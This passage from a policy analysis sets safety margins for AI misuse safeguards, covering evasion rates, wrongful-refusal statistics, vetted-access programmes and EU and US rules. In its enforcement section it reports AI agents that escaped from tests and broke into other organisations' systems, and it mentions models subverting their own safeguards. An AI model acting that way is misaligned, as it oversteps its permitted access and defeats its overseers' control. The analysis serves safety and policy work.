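This gives a margin of 0.8 of a step. Suppose "three times as high" means that there is a 5 per cent chance of a larger error. If the errors are lognormal, a combined factor of 6.7 also leaves a 5 per cent chance that harm exceeds T, whereas a factor of 27 leaves a 0.2 per cent chance. A developer that multiplies its margins is therefore using a 99.8 per cent rule instead of a 95 per cent rule, perhaps without meaning to.

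The calculation changes if the errors tend to occur together:

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Factor needed for 95 per cent assurance | Chance that harm exceeds T with a factor of 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14.7 | 12% |
| 1 | 27 | 17% |

Errors about misuse often occur together. A bypass that spreads online raises the evasion rate and may persuade more people to attempt misuse. A team that knows too little biology may underestimate both how many misusers get useful answers and what they can do with those answers. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose the lower end of every range.

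Misusers also pick out the errors that favour them. Suppose a developer builds five products on one model, each with its own safeguards, and each evasion rate is independently uncertain with the same median of 1 per cent and spread of 1.5. If misusers share what they know, they will all go to the weakest product, so overestimates and underestimates won't partly cancel out as they would in an average over the five. The highest of the five rates has a median of 5.4 per cent, and the developer would have to assume 32 per cent for 95 per cent assurance, compared with 11.8 per cent for a single product. The random-error formula can therefore give much too small a margin for safeguards, even where it works well for instruments.

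Multiplying all the margins together has the opposite problem. If a risk estimate has eight uncertain inputs, each with a threefold margin, the combined factor is 3⁸, or 6,561, which is a margin of 3.8 steps. Since the median-based limit was two steps above c₀, the new limit is almost two steps below c₀, and the developer couldn't release models that, by its own best estimate, would be safe even without safeguards. If the errors are independent, the random-error formula gives a factor of only 22.

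A reasonable compromise is to combine ordinary measurement errors as random ones, then multiply by a separate factor for any error that an opponent chooses or that affects several inputs together. Two threefold measurement errors combine to a factor of 4.7, and a separate threefold factor brings the total to about 14. The developer should also count each doubt only once. NOAA Fisheries, for example, has fishery councils allow for unreported catch in the target, or in the catch limit if there is no target. A developer that raises its evasion rate to cover undetected misuse, and then lowers the deployment threshold for the same reason, has counted the same doubt twice.

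### Two proposals for AI

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes one of the few proposals with numbers. It reviews Anthropic's original safety policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stronger protections at each level. It tentatively suggests basing the ASL-4 threshold on the most risk that regulators in other industries tolerate, and setting the ASL-3 threshold two orders of magnitude lower.

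Anderson-Samways and colleagues take the gap from safety regulators, who often set both a maximum tolerable risk and a "broadly acceptable" one, generally about 100 times lower. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, the maximum ranges from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Britain's safety regulator adopted the higher figure in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter, while the Czech Republic uses the lower one for hazardous facilities. Anderson-Samways and colleagues want even lower figures for events that would kill 10,000 or a million people.

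These thresholds apply to the risk before any safeguards, so the proposal has a built-in margin against undetected misuse. Suppose a company sets its ASL-4 threshold at one in 10,000 a year and its ASL-3 threshold at one in a million. A model between the two needs ASL-3 safeguards, but even if those safeguards fail completely, the risk stays below the maximum. An evasion rate of 1 per cent would reduce the risk from any such model to one in a million or less. At 11.8 per cent, the most capable model in the range would pose about 12 times the broadly acceptable risk, but only 12 per cent of the maximum. Above the ASL-4 threshold, however, safety depends on the safeguards working, and the company again needs a rule for uncertain evasion rates.

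Anderson-Samways and colleagues also argue for stating thresholds as absolute risks. Anthropic's provisional ASL-4 threshold for misuse was the point where AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. The researchers cite an estimate that, without AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people is above 1 per cent. Before reaching that threshold, AI could therefore add 100 times the risk allowed by the most tolerant regulator in their comparison. A threshold set relative to existing risk would also rise if the world became more dangerous for other reasons, and a company could choose whichever estimate of the existing risk suited it.

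The gap of two orders of magnitude is easier to justify than the position of either threshold. The range of maximum risks spans six orders of magnitude, so a company's choice within it matters far more than the gap. Analysts also cannot measure probabilities this low. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest using qualitative thresholds alongside the numbers and eventually having a government or industry body set the standard.

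Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose margins in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* but don't specify their size in terms of risk. They advise "highly conservative" thresholds because risk estimates are uncertain, tests may miss some of what a model can do, and the kinds and scale of AI risk are growing. They would act when a model brings a "substantial" increase in risk, before it reaches a "severe" one. If the red line is a model that can copy itself without human help, they would set the threshold several levels earlier.

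For models with downloadable weights, they suggest setting the threshold for dangerous knowledge well below that of a human expert, such as halfway. The size of this margin depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, halfway is one doubling below the expert's level, or about four months of progress at the rate assumed earlier. On Tern's test, where risk rose tenfold between 80 and 85 problems solved, a threshold of 40 instead of 80 could be a margin of many steps. A regulator would have to convert "halfway" into expected harm to judge whether the margin was adequate.

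Raman and colleagues also recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards (the worst-case rule). They wrote in early 2025 that users could trivially bypass virtually all safeguards or remove them through fine-tuning. That is still true for models with downloadable weights, but it is now too pessimistic as a general claim about hosted models, since testers have needed hours of expert work to break some recent safeguards. The worst-case rule is still sensible for the worst harms, because the testers usually broke the safeguards eventually.

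When a developer has a numerical estimate of uplift, Raman and colleagues describe two possible tests: whether the average uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. If the interval includes the threshold, they recommend a larger study to narrow the interval. They also warn against setting a threshold so low that any detectable increase in risk counts as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason not to look for small increases. Small increases should lead to more testing instead.

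One proposal is to keep thresholds flexible so that developers can adjust them as tests and safeguards improve. Adjusting them is sensible if new evidence has narrowed the uncertainty. But a developer will be most tempted to reduce its margin when the margin is about to delay a release, so it should commit in advance to what evidence would justify a reduction.

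## Restricting who gets access, and what strict limits cost legitimate users

Widening the safety margin delays a developer's releases and reduces its sales. It also makes the model refuse more requests from customers who mean no harm, such as chemists, students and security researchers. This is Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which applies to nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI.

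### Weighing misuse against use

To judge whether a restriction is worthwhile, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys.

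The value ratio is very high for applications like DeepNude, which removed people's clothing in photographs. Society loses almost nothing if a restriction makes such a product useless. Software for discovering medicines is a harder case because most of its uses are good. Anderljung and Hazell still think the possible misuse is severe enough to justify spending a lot on a precise restriction.

Restrictions on capability often have a poor targetedness ratio because they act before anyone can see what the user does with an answer. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from someone hired to protect it. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that act later, because these can use more information. They accept restrictions on capability when the potential harm is high, later defences are weak and the restriction is targeted, but these conditions are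 not always met. Fraudulent emails written for a particular victim, for example, are hard to block selectively because they can look just like marketing. A filter strict enough to stop them could noticeably interfere with ordinary use.

Legitimate users can also gain from restrictions. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, which would make email much less useful.

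### A hundred misusers among ten million users

Misusers are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a model has 10 million users, 100 of them misusers, and the developer can choose between two detectors.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misusers caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of innocent users flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Misusers missed | 5 | 1 |
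| Innocent users flagged | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Misusers among those flagged | 1 in 106 | 1 in 1,011 |

Switching from detector A to detector B catches four more misusers and flags 90,000 more innocent people, or 22,500 for each extra misuser. If a flag stops all use by the person flagged, including misuse, A is better than no detector when a misuser does at least 105 times as much harm as an innocent user loses. B is better than no detector when that ratio is at least about 1,010. But a developer that already has A should switch to B only if the ratio is at least 22,500.

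The switch also cuts the evasion rate from 5 to 1 per cent, which raises the capability limit by 0.7 of a step. The developer could therefore release a more capable model at the same level of risk, but the switch would burden 90,000 more innocent users.

How much they lose depends on what happens after a flag. If each loses an account worth $200 a year, the total is $18 million, or $4.5 million per extra misuser caught. If each misuser has a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, as in Tern's case, the attack would have to do $45 billion of damage to justify the switch. If each user loses only one answer, worth $1, the figure falls to $225 million. Anthropic chose a mild response for some of the riskier requests to Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead.

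Human reviewers could clear some of the innocent users. At ten minutes a case, one person would need about a year to review detector A's cases and about ten years to review detector B's. But a reviewer who sees only a conversation about toxins may be no better than the detector at telling a chemist from a terrorist.

Another option is to act only on repeated warning signs, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging users by their behaviour across many outputs. If detector B had to flag a user on two separate occasions, and its errors were independent, it would flag only about 1,000 innocent people and miss two misusers, fewer of each than detector A. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a toxicologist whose work sets off the detector once will probably set it off again.

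### How often safeguards block harmless work

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports both kinds of error for the refusals it trains into its models, using biology prompts:

| Model | Severe requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, unsafe answers fell by a factor of almost 30 while wrongful refusals doubled. Astra still does better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, so better training can reduce both errors. Making the same detector stricter reduces unsafe answers only by increasing wrongful refusals.

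These rates come from prompts that OpenAI selected, so they don't show how often ordinary users are wrongly refused. A biologist who sends 50 similar prompts a day would be wrongly refused about once a day, while someone who never asks about biology won't get this kind of refusal at all.

Strict limits hinder legitimate users much more in cybersecurity. Defenders often write a proof of concept, a working demonstration that an attacker could exploit a flaw, to decide which flaws to fix first. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the proof-of-concept tasks in OpenAI's tests, compared with 92 per cent under the reduced safeguards meant for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's security, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. The standard safeguards therefore block nearly all of this work, for defenders as well as attackers.

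OpenAI knowingly accepted some of this disruption to users. Before the release, it said it expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at first than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

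Comparing Anthropic's public Fable models with its restricted Mythos models gives a rough measure of how much safeguards hinder scientists, because each pair shares one underlying model. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. The average scientist would hardly notice a difference of 0.7 points. Safeguards seem to hinder mainly the few people whose legitimate work closely resembles misuse.

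### A higher limit for vetted users

Because these people are few, a developer can check who they are and give them more access than everyone else. Suppose 20,000 security professionals among the 10 million users apply for vetted access, and the developer approves them along with one of the 100 misusers. It then switches off blocking for the vetted group and keeps detector A for everyone else.

Before the change, about five misusers a year got through. About five in the public group still do, plus the one with vetted access, so total harm rises by about a fifth. The developer can offset this by lowering the capability limit for both groups by less than a tenth of a step. The change lets 20,000 professionals work without refusals.

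This result depends on the infiltrator being an average misuser. If someone skilled enough to deceive the vetting process is also ten times as likely to succeed as other misusers, the limit has to fall by more than 0.4 of a step. The developer therefore has good reason to keep monitoring vetted users and to block the most dangerous requests even for them.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI opened its vetted-access programme in February 2026 with OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April the company was putting less emphasis on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI described the access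 levels as follows:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Any user | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved businesses only, with rare exceptions |
| Intended work | Code review and patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised attacks on systems, research on new flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
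| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. OpenAI can still refuse applicants who meet these conditions. It may ask organisations about their security expertise and planned work. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. They must also switch on the reduced safeguards, which are off by default.

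Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced Astra's release in September, it gave only a handful of partners full access to the model's cyber abilities. Daybreak Blue customers were to get this access later. Almost three months on, they still had standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also had Red. The 92 per cent completion rate for proof-of-concept tasks therefore applies to a setting that many approved defenders could not yet use with Astra.

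Ordinary subscribers had to wait for Astra too. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman apologised within hours of the launch for a "messy rollout" that had frustrated paying users.

### Anthropic's programmes

In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It has since opened two application routes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2 through either program.

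Anthropic's 30-day data retention applies to Mythos models by default, but some customers in the cyber programme already had agreements that the company would keep none of their data, which still apply for now. Anthropic is developing a system that would run its safety monitoring on records the customer stores. Until that is available, the company will have less data if it needs to investigate one of these customers.

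In August, Anthropic also began giving people the results of Mythos's work without direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a customer can have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. This makes an approved account less useful to a misuser while still giving customers their patches. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws in somebody else's software would also help an attacker. The service is meant for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can check ownership.

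Little is known about how often vetting fails. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope as risks among trusted users. The company gave its existing individual users until 1 October to add a physical security key, which suggests that it takes account theft seriously. But neither company says in its programme description how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users it later removes, so outsiders can't estimate the evasion rate for vetted access.

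The companies could partly measure how often they approve malicious applicants by submitting fake applications. If 300 independent fake applications were all rejected, the rule of three would put the true approval rate for similar applicants below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A hostile state that used a real security company as cover would be much harder to imitate.

### Do restrictions leave systems unpatched?

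Some defenders argue that withholding these abilities makes everyone less safe, because attackers will find the same flaws with other tools. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report in which security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

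The number of flaws that the newest models find supports the case for restricting access. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, even though its developers had already used several generations of AI models to strengthen the browser, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, which a well-funded attacker with a similar model could afford.

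Anthropic replies that restricted access gives defenders a head start. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start looking for flaws when defenders do, and they need only one that nobody has fixed. The Firefox and Linux results also fit this argument, since OpenAI's own researchers found the flaws before any customer had GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla could then send fixes to millions of people who had no access to the model.

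This works well for widely used software with public code, but it does much less for hospitals or water companies with their own systems, which OpenAI's researchers are unlikely to examine. These organisations have to get access themselves or rely on a supplier that has it. Axios observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Those decisions will probably favour large organisations with security staff who can complete an application.

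Finding flaws faster also helps only if people install the fixes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Anyone who takes a month to install an update could be exposed for almost the whole month. On balance, the argument for a head start seems stronger for the most capable models, provided the developer uses the time to get fixes to organisations outside its programme.

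### Open weights and the time a restriction buys

Releasing a model's weights for download is the extreme case of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The developer blocks no innocent users, but it gives up its safeguards, its monitoring and any chance of withdrawing the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of an older open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. The developer also can't learn much from its safety tests about the modified versions that other people make and share.

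Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, repeat each other's research and examine the model without the developer's permission. Toh and Jain would therefore keep open weights for models with deliberately limited abilities, require more identification as capability rises, and offer the most capable models only through controlled access. They want independent bodies, rather than developers, to define the tiers. However, one country's rules wouldn't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a frontier model, so the scheme would need wide international agreement.

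Without such an agreement, a restriction on closed models works only until an open model has the same ability. Estimates from 2025 put open models three months to a year behind closed ones in general, depending on the measure, but the lag for cyberattacks in late 2026 could be outside that range. The lag can also be close to zero for a particular skill. In August 2025, for example, an open-weight model nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on biology questions. If capability doubles every four months, open models that are six months behind are at about a third of the frontier level.

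How much the lag helps defenders depends on how fast they fix flaws. Suppose a new closed model can find a set of flaws, and vetted defenders start fixing them at once. If each flaw has a constant chance of being fixed each day, the share still open when attackers get an equivalent model is exp(−lag / average time to fix).

| Lag of open models | Flaws still open if a fix takes six months on average | Flaws still open if a fix takes three months on average |
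|---|---|---|
| Three months | 61% | 37% |
| Six months | 37% | 14% |
| Twelve months | 14% | 2% |

Halving the time to fix a flaw is worth as much as doubling the lag, and developers and defenders can work on it directly. A developer that waits two months before admitting any defenders loses two months of the lag. Theft of the weights could end the head start immediately, and distillation could shorten it. OpenAI says more groups are trying to distil its models, which is another reason to limit who can use the most capable ones.

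Once an open model has a given ability, blocking that ability in a closed model mostly inconveniences honest users, though it may still stop a novice who can't run an open model. Restrictions should therefore shift to more advanced abilities as frontier models improve. OpenAI's tiers already work roughly this way. Daybreak Blue is enough to reduce refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Daybreak Red.

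## What laws require, and how developers can avoid a limit

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own access tiers and can change them. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice has less freedom, because it promises to include a safety margin each time it decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine developers that break the law behind the code.

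### The margin in Measure 4.1

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* for developers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.1, a developer promises to sort each large-scale risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The developer also promises to explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.

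When it applies the tiers to a model, it has to leave a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

| What may change or be wrong | Examples in the code | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Capability improves after the assessment | Growth between tests (g) and improvements by users (u) |
| Risk assessments | Tests miss some of what the model can do, or similar assessments have been inaccurate | Under-elicitation (m) |
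| Safeguards | Mitigations are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | Evasion rate (e) |

A jailbreak circumvents a model's safeguards, and anyone who downloads the model's weights can deactivate them. "Subverted" probably covers cases where a model undermines its own safeguards, since the code mentions defences against this elsewhere.

Measure 4.1 doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Tern's developer doubled its measured evasion rate of 2 per cent. A developer that wanted 95 per cent assurance would have multiplied that rate by about 12 and held the model back, and both could call their margin appropriate. The code also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and it is hard to say what a margin below "critical" would mean.

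Lawyers could narrow the meaning of "appropriate", though not to a specific number, by looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses this method on a different part of the code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. Applied to safety margins, the method would favour large ones for severe and poorly understood risks, because the code's recitals tie a developer's effort to the size of the risk and invoke the precautionary principle where data are lacking.

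The reporting rules may constrain developers more. Before release, a developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release, details the margin and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For Tern, one such condition would be an evasion rate above 10 per cent. If the AI Office later learned that the rate was 15 per cent, the developer could hardly argue that its original reasoning still held.

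Undetected misuse could still be left out of this process. The code requires developers to monitor their models after release, and suggests collecting information about users who break the rules as one way to do so. But Measure 4.1 doesn't explicitly require developers to estimate the cases they miss. The best basis for demanding such an estimate is the reference to the accuracy of past assessments, since a developer can't judge its past evasion estimates without some idea of what it missed.

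If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, or expects it to become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act before going ahead. The developer may have to restrict, withhold or recall the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

Signing the code is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, and it requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it doesn't mention a safety margin. A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, must show another way that it complies with the Act, and could argue that its own method needs no separate margin.

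Under the AI Act, developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards exist. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, seems to overstate this benefit when it describes the reward for signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a developer that follows the code is complying with the Act. The Act uses that phrase for the official standards. Even so, most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

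CSET points out that developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, but thinks that defining the tiers in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is only partial, because a developer can update its framework at any time if it records how and why, and it has five business days after confirming an update to show it to the AI Office.

Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, like the one that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release. The AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions on evidence and procedure, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. This should make it harder for each developer to treat the last release as the new baseline.

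### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. On 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. In one set, it asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

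In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

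The case may depend on whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing, but apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the rules cover only models already on sale. Either way, the incidents involved agents acting without permission, so the case could end without anyone examining a margin against misuse by customers.

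Even a careful investigation of margins would have to start from the developers' own definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers make consequential choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The percentile a developer uses to set its margin would be a good choice to include, because outsiders could learn from one number how often the developer is prepared to be wrong.

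### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review whether those safeguards are adequate before release. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

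New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version follows SB 53 closely, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Neither law requires a safety margin. SB 53's mention of circumvention refers to a model getting round its developer's oversight during internal use, not a customer getting round the safeguards. A Californian developer could therefore comply with SB 53 even if its framework assumed that its safeguards always worked, as long as it published the framework and followed it. Critics could then at least see the assumption.

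California's SB 53 might still lead developers towards a safety margin. The law, as quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), requires a company's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If margins became standard practice in Europe, a company would have to explain in its SB 53 framework how it had taken them into account.

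### What developers have shown

METR gives an example of what compliance could look like, though not as a recommendation. Its hypothetical developer runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, and fully assesses its most capable model on sale at least every six months, with some exceptions. The light tests mean a model can progress unnoticed by at most a factor of two in effective compute, which quantifies one part of the margin. In an early version of the example, a model reached the developer's cyber tier when it could solve, half the time, problems that take a median human expert eight hours.

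Real developers have disclosed less. In July 2026, OpenAI explained how its practices align with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But neither OpenAI nor Google has published the size of its margin. The reports developers send to the AI Office might include a margin, though the public won't usually see them. CSET notes that a developer has to publish summaries only for models that could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

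Independent reviewers have mostly been unimpressed. CSET summarises assessments made before the code. These found that almost no company had defined how much risk was acceptable, and that fewer than half reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities such as help with bioterrorism. Later in 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on risk, without which nobody can say how large a company's safety margin is.

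### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can abandon even a clear public commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. If only the careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, welcomed its emphasis on public reporting but worried that without a fixed point at which the company had to stop, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

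Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a misuser turned away by one company can often use another's model. But it also applies to nearly any safeguard that costs money, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead. If the promise lapses when competition is intense, it won't apply when the company is most tempted to cut its safety margin.

The EU code may still bind Anthropic to part of the promise. Anthropic has signed the code, and Measure 4.2 lets a signatory proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, with no exception for a company that is behind its rivals. Anthropic still decides what is acceptable, but if it based that decision on what competitors were doing, it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

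### Models below the compute threshold

None of these rules matters to a developer whose model falls outside them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, its developer's figures give

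6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24

This is a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3's base model further, at a small fraction of the original cost, to make R1, whose stronger reasoning caused the concern about misuse mentioned earlier. The presumption therefore did not apply to a model that competed with the best available in early 2025.

Such misses become more common as training gets more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations today would need about 10^24 in two years. Training compute also doesn't count what happens after training. Users can let a model work longer on each task, which greatly improved performance in the cyber-range tests, without changing the training total. A developer can also stop training just below the threshold.

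Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models along with many harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 models are above 10^25 operations and ten of them are dangerous. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would add 1,000 models, two of them dangerous. A regulator with 100 staff would go from two models per person to twelve, and might overlook problems in the original ten dangerous ones.

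The experts who led the drafting of the code worried about this even at the present threshold. They wrote the safety rules for about five to fifteen developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption and explore capability-based criteria. The Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For a model like R1, that seems better than lowering the threshold for everyone, although it depends on someone noticing the model first.

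### When breaking the rule is cheaper

A developer that the rules do cover may still decide that breaking them is worth the risk. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard analysis in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A rational offender compares what it gains from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For the offender to bear the full cost of the harm, the fine has to be

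fine = harm / chance of detection and punishment

Suppose a developer could cause $1 billion of expected harm by skipping a safeguard, and the regulator would catch it one time in ten. The fine should then be $10 billion, so that the expected penalty equals the expected harm. If the developer's yearly revenue is $50 billion, the EU can fine it at most $1.5 billion, so the expected penalty is only $150 million. A developer that earns an extra $200 million by releasing early would still profit. Under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, the expected penalty for a single violation would be $100,000.

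Besides fines, a developer risks losing customers and, in the EU, access to the market, which could cost it far more than 3 per cent of its revenue. But the expected penalty still depends on the chance of detection, which in turn depends on staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. Because fines are capped, hiring investigators is one of the few ways left to raise the expected penalty.

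### How a stricter limit can raise total harm

Viscusi and Zeckhauser showed in *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (1979) that tightening a standard can make outcomes worse if the expected penalty for violating it stays fixed. Firms that comply with the stricter standard perform better, but complying costs more, so some firms stop complying. Those firms have no reason to meet even the old standard, because they risk the same penalty either way.

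Suppose that, without a rule, 20 per cent of misuse attempts would evade the safeguards of each of ten developers. Each percentage point of evasion causes $10 million of harm a year per developer. Halving the evasion rate costs the most efficient developer $10 million a year, the next $20 million, and so on up to $100 million for the least efficient. Each further halving costs a developer the same amount again. A developer complies with the rule if doing so costs no more than the expected penalty. The table compares expected penalties of $150 million a year, from a 10 per cent chance of detection, and $300 million a year, from a 20 per cent chance.

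| Highest evasion rate allowed | Developers that comply, 10% detection | Total harm per year | Developers that comply, 20% detection | Total harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | $2 billion | – | $2 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $1 billion | 10 | $1 billion |
| 5% | 7 | $950 million | 10 | $500 million |
| 2.5% | 5 | $1.13 billion | 10 | $250 million |
| 1.25% | 3 | $1.44 billion | 7 | $690 million |

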